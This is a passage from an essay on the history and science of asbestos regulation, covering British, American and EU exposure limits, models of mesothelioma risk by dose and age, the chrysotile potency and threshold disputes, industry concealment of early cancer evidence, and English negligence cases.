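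Ministers had still not changed the limits when Yorkshire Television broadcast *Alice, a Fight for Life* in 1982. The documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at Acre Mill for a few months. Doll criticised it as unscientific and emotional. The new limits took effect in January 1983, and Gee and Greenberg credit the programme with prompting the government to act on Simpson's recommendations and then, in 1984, to go further. Jefferson's case illustrates what the 1968 method could not capture, because a few months at even 20 f/ml would amount to less than 10 fibre-years, far below the 112 that the society had accepted.

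The table lists the main limits and the diseases they were based on. Where it gives only one figure, that limit applied to chrysotile and usually to other types of asbestos as well.

| Year | Place | Limit (f/ml) | Disease behind the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Britain | 2; crocidolite 0.2 | Asbestosis; for crocidolite, probably mesothelioma |
| 1972 | United States | 5, falling to 2 in 1976 | Mainly asbestosis |
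| 1983 | Britain | 1; amosite 0.5; crocidolite 0.2 | Asbestosis and cancer |
| 1984 | Britain | 0.5; amosite 0.2 | Mainly cancer |
| 1986 | United States | 0.2 | Cancer and asbestosis |
| 1994 | United States | 0.1 | Cancer and asbestosis |
| 2006 | Britain | 0.1 for all types | Mainly cancer |
| 2025 | European Union | 0.01 | Cancer |

The 1983 chrysotile limit equals the level that Berry's cautious calculation would have given, so Britain could have adopted it in 1969 on the evidence from asbestosis alone. Every reduction below that limit had to be justified by cancer, or at least by a different view of how much risk was acceptable.

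In the United States, OSHA proposed a limit of 0.5 f/ml in October 1975, but the limit stayed at 2 f/ml until 1986. OSHA justified the 1986 rule by the risk of lung cancer and other diseases as well as asbestosis, and wrote a separate standard for construction, where conditions differed from those in factories. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA's Asbestos Standard*, part of a collection of industry predictions about regulation, credits union litigation with the later reduction to 0.1 f/ml and says the industry had called even the 2 f/ml limit technically infeasible.

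Greenberg (2004), in *The British approach to asbestos standard setting*, explains the British figures differently. He found that each standard the authorities accepted matched what factories could reasonably achieve, given their technology and costs. If so, the disease calculations may have justified numbers the authorities would have chosen anyway. The 1968 data fit this explanation only loosely. Even in weaving and plaiting, the cleaner jobs at Rochdale, the men's average exposure had been between 3 and about 4 f/ml, so meeting the new limit did require lower exposure than in the past. But these averages covered decades of work, and conditions may have been much better by 1968. Feasibility and asbestosis could also both have influenced the limit, since a calculation that left out cancer was more likely to produce a figure factories could meet.

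Britain banned the import and use of crocidolite and amosite in the mid-1980s and of chrysotile in 1999, the same year a European directive extended a near-total ban across the Community. Regulators can ban asbestos without knowing the dose that causes mesothelioma. Greenberg writes that the European authorities had decided that asbestos was unsafe in use and that neither technology nor the economy depended on it. In the second part of that judgement, they rejected Berry's starting assumption.

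### What the microscope could count

Optical counts miss fibres thinner than about 0.2 microns. In an experiment described by NIOSH, Wagner and his colleagues injected glass fibres into the chests of rats. Four of the 32 rats given fibres with a typical width of 0.12 microns developed mesothelioma, but none of those given 1.8-micron fibres did. A routine optical count would have missed most of the thinner fibres. Injection bypasses the lung's defences, so the result is a poor guide to how many people would fall ill, but it is evidence against assuming that the fibres missed by optical counts are harmless. Peto also expected electron microscope counts to be more relevant than optical ones.

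Inspectors kept the optical method because it was quick and cheap. The US Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) uses an electron microscope to re-examine samples when the optical count suggests that someone has breathed too much asbestos. The second examination catches false alarms, such as harmless fibres that look like asbestos, but not samples that pass the optical test because most of their fibres are too thin to see.

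A count also measures only the air around the sampling device. At the Lyon conference, an investigator presented measurements from a British hospital where contractors were spraying asbestos onto the steel frame. The air contained 7 f/ml beside the operator and only 0.03 f/ml fifteen feet away. The operator wore a respirator, so by these figures everyone was reasonably well protected. The speakers pointed out that other building workers might later handle the dried waste without protection. They also mentioned joiners, fitters and labourers, who were not classed as asbestos workers and often did not know of the danger.

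### British, American and European limits now

Britain and the United States both have a limit of 0.1 f/ml, a twentieth of the 1969 figure. Britain averages exposure over four hours and the United States over eight, so a worker who breathes 0.15 f/ml for four hours and clean air for the next four exceeds the British limit but not the American one. Short-term exposure may average up to 0.6 f/ml over ten minutes in Britain and 1 f/ml over 30 minutes in the United States.

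The countries differ more over whether asbestos can be used at all. Britain has allowed almost no new use since 1999, and its limit now mainly protects people who repair or demolish old buildings. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not ban the remaining uses of chrysotile until March 2024, and it allowed years for some of them to be phased out. IERF (2026), a report to the agency that stresses the lower potency of chrysotile, puts American use at about 300 tons a year, down from about 560,000 tons around 1980.

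The European Union now has a limit ten times stricter than either country's. A directive of November 2023 lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01 f/ml, averaged over eight hours, and gave member states until 21 December 2025 to apply it. Britain had left the Union and was not bound by the directive. The new limit is a tenth of the level that British officials in the late 1980s treated as the lowest the optical method could detect. Laboratories can measure lower concentrations by drawing more air through each filter, provided that other dust does not clog it, but this does not make the thinnest fibres visible.

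The directive therefore requires member states to switch to electron microscopy, or a method at least as good, from 21 December 2029. They can then either keep the limit of 0.01 f/ml and count fibres thinner than 0.2 microns, or exclude those fibres and lower the limit to 0.002 f/ml. The first option is stricter only for dust in which the thin fibres outnumber the thicker ones by more than four to one.

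## How much mesothelioma low doses cause

The British limit of 2 f/ml was based on a cumulative dose of 112 fibre-years, which counted dust breathed at age 20 the same as dust breathed at 60. Age at exposure matters a great deal for mesothelioma, because a fibre inhaled in youth has much longer to cause a tumour.

Asbestosis and mesothelioma also respond differently to a lower dose. Halving the dust may make a severe case of asbestosis mild. A cancer such as mesothelioma grows from a single cell that has gone through several rare changes. Less dust makes such a cell less likely to arise, but it does not make the resulting tumour any less deadly. If the risk of mesothelioma is proportional to dose, halving the dust halves the number of deaths.

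### Why early exposure counts for more

*Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) analysed 17,800 North American insulation workers followed from 1967 to 1979. By the age of 80, 236 of them had died of mesothelioma. Thirty years after starting the work, men who had started at 40 had no higher death rates from the disease than men who had started at 20, which suggests that ageing did not make them more susceptible. The death rate depended on the time since first exposure and rose as roughly the third or fourth power of that time. With the best-fitting power, 3.2, doubling the time multiplies the yearly death rate by about nine.

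A man who started insulation work at 20 had about a 15 per cent chance of dying of mesothelioma before 80. The chance was 7 per cent for a man who started at 30, 3 per cent at 40, and below 1 per cent for similar work begun at 50. Four other groups, including amosite factory workers with quite brief exposure and Australian crocidolite miners, fitted the same curve. Insulators who had joined the trade before 1922 or after 1946 had rates below the curve.

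Lung cancer follows a different pattern because asbestos seems to act on a late stage of the disease, so extra cases can appear within about ten years of intense exposure in middle age. Among smokers who started insulation work at 25 or later, asbestos caused about four lung cancers for every mesothelioma, compared with fewer than two among those who started younger. Peto and colleagues inferred that mesothelioma might be the main cancer risk, even for smokers, when exposure begins in childhood. The neighbours in Newhouse and Thompson's London study had been exposed at an average age of eight and a half.

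### The standard formula

Very few mesotheliomas appear in the first ten or fifteen years. Peto and colleagues found that a simpler curve fitted this early period better, with no risk for ten years and then a rate that grows as the square of the remaining time. Risk assessors commonly apply that curve to each year's dust separately and add up the contributions. For someone who breathes a constant level of dust for several years, the sum is:

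incidence = K × f × [(t − 10)³ − (t − 10 − d)³]

Here *incidence* is the chance of developing mesothelioma in a given year, *K* is a measure of the fibre's potency, *f* is the dust level in fibres per millilitre, *d* is the number of years of exposure and *t* is the number of years since exposure began. The first cube gives the rate for someone whose exposure never stopped, and the second subtracts the part of that rate a person avoided by leaving. The full formula applies once *t* is greater than 10 + *d*. Before then the second cube is left out, and the incidence is zero for the first ten years.

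Suppose one man insulates pipes for two years from the age of 18, and another does the same work for ten years from the age of 45. Both breathe the same kind of asbestos at 2 fibres per millilitre of air.

| At age 70 | Two years from age 18 | Ten years from age 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | 4 fibre-years | 20 fibre-years |
| Years since first exposure | 52 | 25 |
| Difference of the cubes | 42³ − 40³ = 10,088 | 15³ − 5³ = 3,250 |
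| Incidence that year | 20,176 × K | 6,500 × K |

The man who started at 18 received a fifth of the dose but has three times the risk, so ranking the two by fibre-years would put their risks in the wrong order.

*K* cancels out of this comparison, but predicting the number of deaths requires a value for it. Investigators estimate it by fitting the formula to the deaths and dust levels recorded for a group of workers. Peto and colleagues lacked detailed dust measurements for the insulators, so they could estimate only a constant that combined potency with exposure. They also warned that a relationship found in one workplace might not hold in another, where the fibres could be longer or finer.

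### The potency of each type

Hodgson and Darnton (2000), in *The quantitative risks of mesothelioma and lung cancer in relation to asbestos*, reviewed the groups of workers whose average cumulative exposure could at least be estimated. They concluded that, for the same dose, the mesothelioma risks from chrysotile, amosite and crocidolite were broadly in the ratio 1:100:500.

Darnton (2023), in *Quantitative assessment of mesothelioma and lung cancer risk*, added longer follow-up and new groups, each exposed mainly to one type of fibre. The middle column below gives mesothelioma deaths per fibre-year of average exposure, for every 1,000 deaths expected from all causes. Since everyone eventually dies, this is roughly the number of mesothelioma deaths among 1,000 workers. The last column roughly converts this into *K*, assuming exposure at about age 30, counting deaths up to age 80 and ignoring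 other causes of death.

| Workers exposed to | Mesothelioma deaths per 1,000, per fibre-year | Approximate K |
|---|---|---|
| Crocidolite | 5.1 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Amosite | 1.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mixed amphiboles at Libby, Montana | 0.3 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chrysotile in textile factories | 0.1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Chrysotile elsewhere | 0.011 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The old ratio is almost unchanged when the amphiboles are compared with chrysotile outside the textile industry, but it is only about 1:12:51 when they are compared with chrysotile in textile factories. Merewether had examined textile workers, and the 1969 limit was also based on data from a textile factory.

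Darnton also estimated that the risk of peritoneal mesothelioma rises with roughly the square of cumulative exposure, and the risk of pleural mesothelioma with a power slightly below one. A hundredth of the dose would therefore carry a ten-thousandth of the peritoneal risk. If the pleural power is 0.9, the same dose would carry a sixty-third of the pleural risk, more than the hundredth that a straight line would give. Nearly all the cases expected at low doses are therefore pleural.

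These curves are based on fairly high doses. The groups with raised mortality had average exposures above 16 fibre-years for crocidolite, 23 for amosite and 28 for chrysotile textiles. The risk at lower doses has to be extrapolated, unless other kinds of study can measure it.

### Light exposure at work, at home and in buildings

Case-control studies can examine lower doses because investigators start with people who already have the disease and ask what they were exposed to. Iwatsubo (1998) studied pleural mesothelioma in a general population and estimated each person's past exposure. The odds of disease rose steadily with dose, to 8.7 times the baseline in the highest group. The study found a significant excess at cumulative doses "probably far below the limits adopted in most industrial countries during the 1980s". Those doses are uncertain because investigators had to reconstruct decades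 of exposure from job histories.

HSE's *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in Britain*, based on interviews with more than 600 patients and 1,400 healthy people, estimated that one in 17 men born in the 1940s who had worked as carpenters for more than ten years before the age of 30 would die of mesothelioma. Few of these men would have thought of themselves as asbestos workers. The formula would predict a high risk for people who started young, though sawing asbestos board could also produce heavy dust.

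Household exposure is harder to measure because nobody sampled the air while wives shook out their husbands' overalls, but the deaths are clear. *Malignant mesothelioma in females* tabulates the results of Ferrante's 2007 study of wives of Italian asbestos workers, in which 11 women developed the disease, about 25 times the expected number. The same table covers a British factory where 16 women and 20 men died of mesothelioma after less than two years of severe exposure. The death rate was 156 per 100,000 a year for the women and 111 for the men, so women's lower rates in the general population probably reflect lower exposure rather than resistance to the disease.

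Experts disagreed most sharply about asbestos in buildings. Tweedale and McCulloch's *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* describes a 1988 conference at Harvard where participants judged the danger negligible, and a 1990 conference in New York where participants warned of harm to thousands of construction workers, office staff and teachers. The two sides did not attend each other's meetings.

Part of the disagreement may have been about whether to count the risk to one person or the deaths in a country. Suppose the air in a school contains amosite at 0.001 f/ml, a hundredth of the present British limit for workers, and treat a school year as a working year. With the value of *K* above, a child who spends ten years there from the age of five has about a 4 in 100,000 chance of dying of mesothelioma by 80. Most people would call that negligible, but it would mean about 400 deaths among ten million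 such children. An office worker who breathed the same air from 20 to 60 would have a lower risk, about 3 in 100,000, despite being exposed for four times as many years.

A more direct approach is to count the asbestos fibres in people's lungs. Gilham, Rake and colleagues (2015), in *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history*, did this for workers and the general population and compared the counts with the risk of mesothelioma. Investigators can use such a relationship to estimate future risk for people born since 1965, who mostly began work after Britain had nearly stopped using asbestos. Much of the asbestos in their lungs must have come from existing buildings. Counting fibres avoids relying on people's memory of exposure, but it works well only for fibres that stay in the lung.

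### The dispute over chrysotile

Chrysotile made up more than 90 per cent of the asbestos used in the twentieth century, and it has been the only type on the market since the last South African amphibole mines closed in 1996. Whether anyone should still sell asbestos therefore depends partly on whether chrysotile causes mesothelioma.

Defenders of chrysotile have a good biological argument. Bernstein writes in *Health risk of chrysotile revisited* that the acid inside scavenger cells breaks long chrysotile fibres into short pieces, which the lung clears quickly. In the inhalation experiments he relies on, long amphibole fibres reached the pleural cavity within seven days, but chrysotile did not.

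The Collegium Ramazzini, an international society of occupational health specialists, also accepts that chrysotile stays in the lung only briefly, but concludes that a lack of fibres decades later cannot disprove past exposure. This is a strong objection to using lung fibre counts as evidence of what caused a particular tumour. If chrysotile can start a cancer before the lung removes it, the fibres will be gone by the time a pathologist looks. The objection does not apply to the rat experiments, though rats live for only two or three years and people have much longer to accumulate damage.

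Pathologists who examined the pleura itself also disagree about which type of asbestos is more common there. In one series, amphiboles outnumbered chrysotile in every sample from the pleura and lungs of exposed people. In studies cited by Tweedale and McCulloch, chrysotile was the main type of fibre in many mesotheliomas, and most of the chrysotile fibres were shorter than five microns, which the standard count leaves out.

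Defenders also blame contamination. Canadian chrysotile contains small amounts of tremolite, an amphibole, and by the late 1980s J. C. McDonald and others were suggesting that tremolite caused all the mesotheliomas among the miners. The Canadian industry paid for much of McDonald's research. A small amount of amphibole could cause a large share of the mesotheliomas. Around 1980, according to IERF, amosite and crocidolite, both amphiboles, made up about 6.6 per cent of American asbestos use. Assuming each ton exposed people equally, they would account for 88 per cent of the mesotheliomas if amphiboles are 100 times as potent as chrysotile, and 46 per cent if they are 12 times as potent.

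Tweedale and McCulloch describe the chrysotile from the Balangero mine in Italy as free of tremolite, so its miners are a useful test of whether chrysotile without tremolite can cause mesothelioma. A table prepared for the British government, *Cohort studies of asbestos exposed populations and lung cancer and mesothelioma*, lists two mesotheliomas among the miners in a 1990 study. More recent data include seven, in a group with 549 expected deaths from all causes. These cases are good evidence that it can. The miners' average dose was about 720 fibre-years, so the data are also evidence that their chrysotile was much less potent than amosite.

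The higher risk in textile factories is still unexplained. Peto and colleagues suggested that factory air contained finer fibres than the air in mines. Others suspect that some factories used more amphibole than their records show. Measurement error could also explain part of the difference, because investigators had to convert old particle counts from Quebec into fibre counts. *Updates on exposure estimation for the Québec cohort of chrysotile miners* acknowledges the criticism that this conversion introduced bias, but notes that nobody has disproved the tremolite explanation. If the conversion gave twice the true fibre level, chrysotile would be twice as potent per fibre as the Quebec figures imply, but closing a hundredfold gap would take a much larger error.

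The main international reviews conclude that chrysotile causes mesothelioma but is less potent than the amphiboles. Lemen (2004), a former acting director of NIOSH who has testified for people suing over asbestos, cites one of these reviews to argue against chrysotile, though that review also finds the amphiboles more potent. Critics of the tremolite theory add that manufacturers cannot remove tremolite from the ore, so people who handle commercial chrysotile breathe both. This combined exposure is probably enough to decide the question for a regulator, whatever the effect of pure chrysotile.

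### Whether there is a threshold

In 1998 the International Programme on Chemical Safety, a body sponsored by three UN agencies, wrote of chrysotile that "no threshold has been identified for carcinogenic risks". This means that nobody has found a dose below which the risk disappears, though people on both sides of the argument often confuse this with the claim that a risk has been measured at every dose.

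Nobody could measure the risk at very low doses directly. Iwatsubo gives the background rate of mesothelioma as one or two cases per million people a year, or roughly one in 10,000 over a lifetime. By Darnton's figures, one fibre-year of chrysotile in a textile factory adds about one more case per 10,000 workers. An investigator who followed 10,000 such workers until they had all died would expect two cases instead of one, and could not distinguish that difference from chance.

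This is why studies that look for a safe dose have such inconsistent results. They usually report the highest dose at which they found no excess disease, called the *no-observed-adverse-effect level*. *Fiber burden and asbestos-related diseases*, a review of earlier reviews, lists values for mesothelioma from below 15 fibre-years to at least 800. A small study can miss a real risk and so report too high a level. *An updated evaluation of reported no-observed adverse effect levels* (2023) drew on 16 studies of chrysotile and did not control for smoking or for other exposure to amphiboles. Smoking matters only for the lung cancers. Unrecorded amphiboles would make chrysotile look more dangerous than it is, so the errors do not all favour the industry.

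The most detailed case for a threshold is in Goodman, Korchevskiy and Wylie's *Comparison of various methodological approaches to model asbestos thresholds for mesothelioma* (2025). Goodman and Korchevskiy work for consultancies. The paper argues that asbestos causes cancer through chronic inflammation, which begins only when fibres overwhelm the lung's defences. It also points out that almost everyone in developed countries has breathed some asbestos, and very few develop mesothelioma. That does not show that a threshold exists, because a straight-line relationship between dose and risk also predicts very few cases from very small doses.

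Their statistical test used six groups of chrysotile miners and factory workers. They varied the deaths and doses at random to allow for uncertainty and fitted a straight line each time. A line that reaches zero deaths at a dose above zero implies a threshold. They put the probability of a threshold at 72 per cent for chrysotile outside textiles, 84 per cent for amosite and 60 per cent for crocidolite. These probabilities are not high, and a relationship that curves upwards could produce the same result without a threshold.

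They tentatively place the threshold for chrysotile outside textiles at about 90 fibre-years. Yet their data include Russian miners and millers whose average dose was 34 fibre-years. This group had 10,351 expected deaths from all causes, so the background rate would account for one or two mesotheliomas, but there were 13. Some of those 13 workers may have had doses far above the average, so the cases do not refute a threshold of 90 fibre-years, but they make it hard to rely on.

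The case against a threshold is also indirect. It rests on the excess of mesothelioma that Iwatsubo found at low estimated doses, Darnton's nearly linear relation between dose and risk for pleural tumours, and the household cases. This evidence doesn't exclude a threshold at a still lower dose. A regulator who assumes there is no threshold will overstate the risk if one exists, but wrongly assuming a threshold of 90 fibre-years will permit deaths that nobody can trace for decades.

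### What the 1969 limit left out

The British Occupational Hygiene Society meant to allow an early sign of asbestosis in 1 per cent of men exposed to 2 f/ml for fifty years. The table below gives estimates, based on Darnton's figures, of how many would have died of mesothelioma under the same conditions. The higher estimate is potency multiplied by dose. The lower one comes from the formula for a man exposed from age 20 to 70, and is about half as large because much of his dose comes too late to add much to his risk. The crocidolite estimates use the separate limit of 0.2 f/ml.

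| Fibre | Dose over fifty years | Predicted mesothelioma deaths per 1,000 men | Men per 1,000 meant to have an early sign of asbestosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysotile, textile factories | 100 fibre-years | 5–10 | 10 |
| Chrysotile, elsewhere | 100 fibre-years | 0.5–1 | 10 |
| Amosite | 100 fibre-years | 60–120 | 10 |
| Crocidolite | 10 fibre-years | 25–50 | No separate target |

The society had studied chrysotile textile work, and for that work the calculation left out a risk of death from mesothelioma about as large as the risk of crackling lungs it was meant to allow. The risk of death may be higher. From seven mesotheliomas among English chrysotile textile workers, Peto and colleagues projected that 10 per cent of men starting at 20 would die of the disease. If dust in that factory averaged between 5 and 10 f/ml, the risk at 2 f/ml would be between 2 and 4 per cent. The projection is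 uncertain because it is based on only seven deaths and some of the men may have breathed crocidolite.

The worst error was to apply the chrysotile limit to amosite. This allowed about six to twelve mesothelioma deaths for every early case of asbestosis that the society had been prepared to accept. The limit was too high to prevent mesothelioma even if amosite is harmless below the threshold that Goodman and colleagues propose, about 1 fibre-year, because a man working at the legal limit would have passed that dose in just over six months.

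## Concealment, weak enforcement and cost as rival explanations

Asbestos companies kept some evidence of cancer out of print, British inspectors rarely prosecuted them, and asbestos was cheap. Any of these could have slowed the response to mesothelioma, even if concern about asbestosis had not drawn attention away from it. How much each explains depends on the disease and the period. A company that hid evidence of lung cancer in 1943 was not necessarily hiding evidence of mesothelioma, and high profits in the 1960s cannot explain why nobody recognised mesothelioma in the 1930s.

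### The Saranac mice

The Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York tested dusts on animals for asbestos companies from the late 1920s. In 1943 its director, Leroy Gardner, told Johns-Manville, the leading American asbestos company, that nine of eleven mice had developed tumours after breathing chrysotile, about six times the usual rate in the laboratory's mice. He needed his sponsors' permission to publish. According to *Hazards of unsettling the dust*, a book review in Times Higher Education, they refused, and Turner & Newall, the parent company of Turner Brothers, passed his uncensored report to its head of research. Gardner died in 1946. When the laboratory published part of his asbestos work in 1951, it left out the tumours.

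The mice later became part of a dispute over why scientists had taken so long to agree that asbestos caused cancer. Philip Enterline, an American epidemiologist, reviewed the opinions scientists had published between 1934 and 1965. He blamed the delay mainly on a lack of experiments and population studies, and partly on American disregard for German research. He thought Gardner had seen only adenomas, benign tumours that mice often develop spontaneously. Ehrlich and Myers (1992) and Corn and Corn (1993) responded with letters to the journal that had published his review. In 1993, Egilman and Hardy accused the industry of manipulating the early animal research.

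Schepers (1995), in *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries*, answered Enterline with a transcript of Gardner's handwritten notes. Schepers was hardly neutral, since he had worked at Saranac and later directed it. The notes partly support him. One mouse had a lung cancer that had spread to its liver and spleen, so it was clearly malignant. In another, Gardner recorded a "fibrosarcoma?" (the question mark is his). But he considered a third mouse's tumour debatable, and in three more he recorded only a small adenoma. Gardner also had no concurrent control group, and the slides have disappeared, so nobody can check his diagnoses.

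Gardner asked the National Cancer Institute to fund a larger study with proper controls. Enterline took this as a sign that Gardner doubted his own result. Schepers replied, correctly, that scientists extend their work for many reasons, but the request does suggest that Gardner thought the first experiment was incomplete.

The laboratory ran a version of his study between 1951 and 1954, with money from the Quebec Asbestos Mining Association. It exposed 179 mice to chrysotile at about 5 million particles per cubic foot, the American guideline for preventing asbestosis. After 14 months, 9.5 per cent of them had tumours, compared with 5.5 per cent of 181 unexposed mice. A difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven. By the time all the mice had died, the ratio of the exposed group's tumour rate to the unexposed group's had risen to 5.7, but nobody published the result.

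Gardner's mice had developed tumours without asbestosis, which was evidence against the theory that cancer arose only as a complication of asbestosis. The companies withheld this evidence, which might have shown that the two diseases were separate, so concealment and masking may have reinforced each other. The concealment also weakens Enterline's explanation, because he blamed the delay on a shortage of experiments that the companies had helped to create.

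But publication might not have persuaded many people. According to the magazine *Science for the People*, NIOSH later judged the Saranac animal work too poor to help set a standard. The experiments also mainly concerned lung tumours in heavily exposed mice, so they gave no particular reason to worry about people who breathed a little asbestos at home.

### The Quebec cases

The laboratory's files also contained evidence of mesothelioma in people. In 1949 Schepers found eleven cases of cancer in the files on Quebec asbestos workers, nine of lung cancer and two of mesothelioma. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's chief attorney, had delivered the material in confidence between 1944 and 1946. Schepers recalls that Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, doctors at the companies' clinics, were astonished to hear of these cases. The doctors were responsible for current employees and knew of six lung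 cancers among about 6,000 of them, while Sabourin was collecting the cases of retired men. Because mesothelioma appears decades after first exposure, this arrangement kept much of the evidence from the doctors.

Schepers included the eleven cases in a report for the South African government. Johns-Manville's chief attorney, Vandiver Brown, asked him to withdraw it, then flew to South Africa to try to get it back.

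The two mesotheliomas did not stay secret for long, because Smith soon mentioned all eleven cancers in a report of his own. Cartier also described two cases in print in 1952, which may well be the same ones. If so, secrecy delayed their publication by six to eight years, and publication made little difference because other doctors did not follow them up. This is a serious problem for the view that concealment explains the late discovery of mesothelioma.

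Concealment did more to obscure lung cancer. *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (Braun and Walmer 1957), the Industrial Hygiene Foundation's report to the mining association, covered men with at least five years' exposure who were in the industry during 1950, so it left out anyone who had retired earlier. Smith and Cartier had suggested the study, and by Schepers's account both had known of the Saranac cases since 1949. Braun and Walmer thanked Sabourin for his help. Schepers believes the investigators never learned of the retired men's cancers, which by then numbered more than seventy. Investigators might have chosen current workers for convenience anyway, but the people helping them knew that this would leave out the retired men's cancers.

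Turner & Newall's failed attempt to stop Doll's paper also concerned lung cancer, and could have delayed publication only briefly. After 1960 the South African industry obstructed research on mesothelioma itself. This cannot explain why nobody had linked asbestos to mesothelioma earlier, but it helps explain why doctors did not properly search some mining districts until the 1980s. South African asbestos production meanwhile rose from almost 200,000 tons in 1960 to 379,000 in 1977.

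### Two prosecutions in 37 years

Gee and Greenberg count only two prosecutions under the 1931 regulations between 1931 and 1968. The number is hard to interpret, because inspectors generally preferred advice to court action and would have had little reason to prosecute factories that obeyed the rules. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics Greenberg and Wikeley, Bartrip argues that the leading company did comply and that independent scientists praised its standards of hygiene. He quotes Donald Hunter, an authority on occupational disease, who wrote in 1955 that the law had been effective in controlling asbestosis.

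Other evidence suggests that enforcement was too weak even in some of the better factories. In 1949 the Chief Inspector of Factories reported that "constant vigilance" was necessary to prevent any slackening. Bill Kerns, who succeeded Knox as Turner & Newall's medical officer, resigned in 1965 because the dust in its factories appalled him. Rochdale workers hired after the regulations took effect still died of lung disease more often than expected.

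Lagging is the clearest case of official inaction. In August 1945 the Chief Inspector wrote to shipbuilders about the danger of asbestosis. He recommended ventilation in confined spaces, and respirators for anyone fitting or removing dry insulation, even temporarily. In his report for 1956, he called the removal of old lagging "a serious health hazard". Yet shipyard laggers had no legal right to breathing apparatus until 1960. Officials knew enough about asbestosis to protect these workers, so masking is not needed to explain why they relied on advice for fifteen years.

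Strict action against asbestosis would have prevented some mesotheliomas as well. Newhouse and Thompson's London patients allow a rough estimate. Of the 51 with a known exposure, at most 13 had worked in processes that the 1931 regulations covered. If risk is proportional to dose, better enforcement that halved the dust in those processes would have prevented about six of the 51 cases. Also halving the dust that reached all the exposed relatives and neighbours would have raised the total to about 16, or nearly a third. Extending the same controls to the 18 workers whose jobs the rules left out would have prevented about nine more.

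These figures are probably too high, because many of the patients started work before the regulations existed. Ventilation that blew dust into the street would not have helped the neighbours. And some workers saved from asbestosis would have lived long enough to develop mesothelioma. But the estimate still suggests that the narrow scope of the rules mattered at least as much as weak enforcement.

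In 2001, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos against a challenge from Canada, which argued that "controlled use" could protect people without a ban. The Appellate Body accepted that controlled use had not been proven effective. Its effectiveness was especially doubtful in building work and home repairs, where exposure is scattered and inspectors seldom see it.

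### Who paid for cheap asbestos

Asbestos sold at a price that left out much of the harm it caused. McCulloch's *Mining Asbestos in South Africa* describes how this worked in the crocidolite and amosite fields. Under a tribute system, companies paid families for the fibre they delivered instead of paying wages. Men blasted the rock, and women and children broke it up by hand. In 1919 a miner received £10 a ton, less the cost of explosives, for a grade that sold for £30 to £50 at the port. The mining laws did not cover these families, so the companies did not have to provide medical care or housing.

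When officials asked for better conditions, managers at the Cape Asbestos Company replied that the mines were too marginal to justify the expense. Between 1946 and 1951 the company paid its shareholders a dividend of more than 20 per cent every year.

This system also made disease harder to discover. The companies recognised only the men as workers, and many women received credit at the company store instead of wages, so nobody knows how many people mined asbestos. Investigators could not have followed these miners as Doll followed the workers on Turner Brothers' payroll. In 1949, a government labour officer saw women and boys working in very dusty mills in the northern Transvaal. Nineteen years after Merewether and Price's report, he wrote that he was "not certain whether the dust is harmful to health". An official who had not heard of asbestosis can't have overlooked another disease because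 of it, so poverty and official neglect are better explanations there.

The low price of asbestos discouraged substitutes even when nobody tried to suppress them. The British Chief Inspector reported in 1956 that the danger had prompted a search for a less harmful material, but that for most uses no suitable alternative existed. Suitability depends partly on price, and some more expensive materials might have become competitive if buyers of asbestos had also paid for the illness it caused. That illness also affected people who had never worked with asbestos, including residents near Turner & Newall's Havelock mine in Swaziland, who developed asbestosis from the dust around them.

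Cost explains more about what happened after 1960, when Cape and its main competitor, the Griqualand Exploration and Finance Company, knew about mesothelioma and kept mining. Cape's profits and output were greatest in the 1960s and 1970s, after South African researchers had established the dangers of its fibre. Griqualand Exploration increased its profits by 32 per cent in 1970. It dismissed concern about crocidolite as unscientific and bought more mines in 1981, although sales had been falling since 1977.

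### Disagreement among historians

Bartrip gives the more lenient account of the British industry. He argues that regulators in the 1920s and 1930s acted promptly against the dangers they recognised, which did not include mesothelioma. He concedes that the 1931 regulations now look too narrow and their dust standards too weak. He dismisses Tage's early warnings about cancer as brief suggestions from an unqualified opportunist.

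Bartrip's longer history of Turner & Newall is *The Way from Dusty Death* (2001). Melling (2005), an essay review that covers the book, refers to his "excursions into historical controversy and polemic". Bartrip acknowledges that the company gave him support and unrestricted access to its archive. This does not make him wrong, and he argues persuasively that nobody in the 1930s had suggested that light or brief exposure was dangerous. He is less persuasive when he cites Doll's research as evidence of the company's good faith, since its directors tried to stop Doll from publishing.

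The economist John Kay also reached a forgiving conclusion after reading Tweedale's critical history *Magic Mineral to Killer Dust* (2000), calling the tragedy "a cruel trick that nature played on us". He thought Turner & Newall's managers were "neither villains nor saints", and that some behaved indefensibly only after the link with mesothelioma became known. Even then, he found their reluctance to close a profitable business understandable.

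Kay's description fits mesothelioma better than lung cancer, because by 1955 Turner & Newall's directors had evidence of a serious cancer risk in their own factory and had tried to stop its publication. McCulloch's account of the South African mines is even harder to reconcile with Kay's view, because the companies there did not adequately control even the dangers they knew about. But neither McCulloch's evidence nor the Saranac papers show that companies had established the link between asbestos and mesothelioma before Wagner and his colleagues did. Historians disagree less about when companies established this link than about how much blame they deserve.

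### What employers should have foreseen

An English court will find an employer negligent only if a reasonable employer, keeping up with the knowledge of the time, would have foreseen a risk of injury. In mesothelioma cases, judges must therefore decide what someone who knew about asbestosis should have suspected.

The law favours victims whose exposure was heavy. In *Margereson v J W Roberts* (1996), the claims concerned people who had played as children in thick dust around a Leeds asbestos factory. The Court of Appeal held that the company need only have foreseen some injury to the lungs, "not necessarily mesothelioma". Under this rule, a company that exposed people to enough dust to cause asbestosis cannot escape liability on the ground that it did not know of the disease they developed. In *Protecting early warners and late victims*, Cranor includes the courts' treatment of these later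 cancers among legal innovations that might guide compensation for other slow-acting harms.

Judges have disagreed about light exposure. *Jeromson v Shell Tankers* (2001) concerned two marine engineers who worked on Shell's ships between 1951 and 1961. They were regularly exposed to dense clouds of dust, usually for minutes at a time. The engineers' side won. Lady Justice Hale thought any careful reader of Merewether and Price would have seen that the effect of much lower exposure was "quite unknown". She concluded that Shell could not assume short bursts were safe, and should have taken precautions or at least sought advice.

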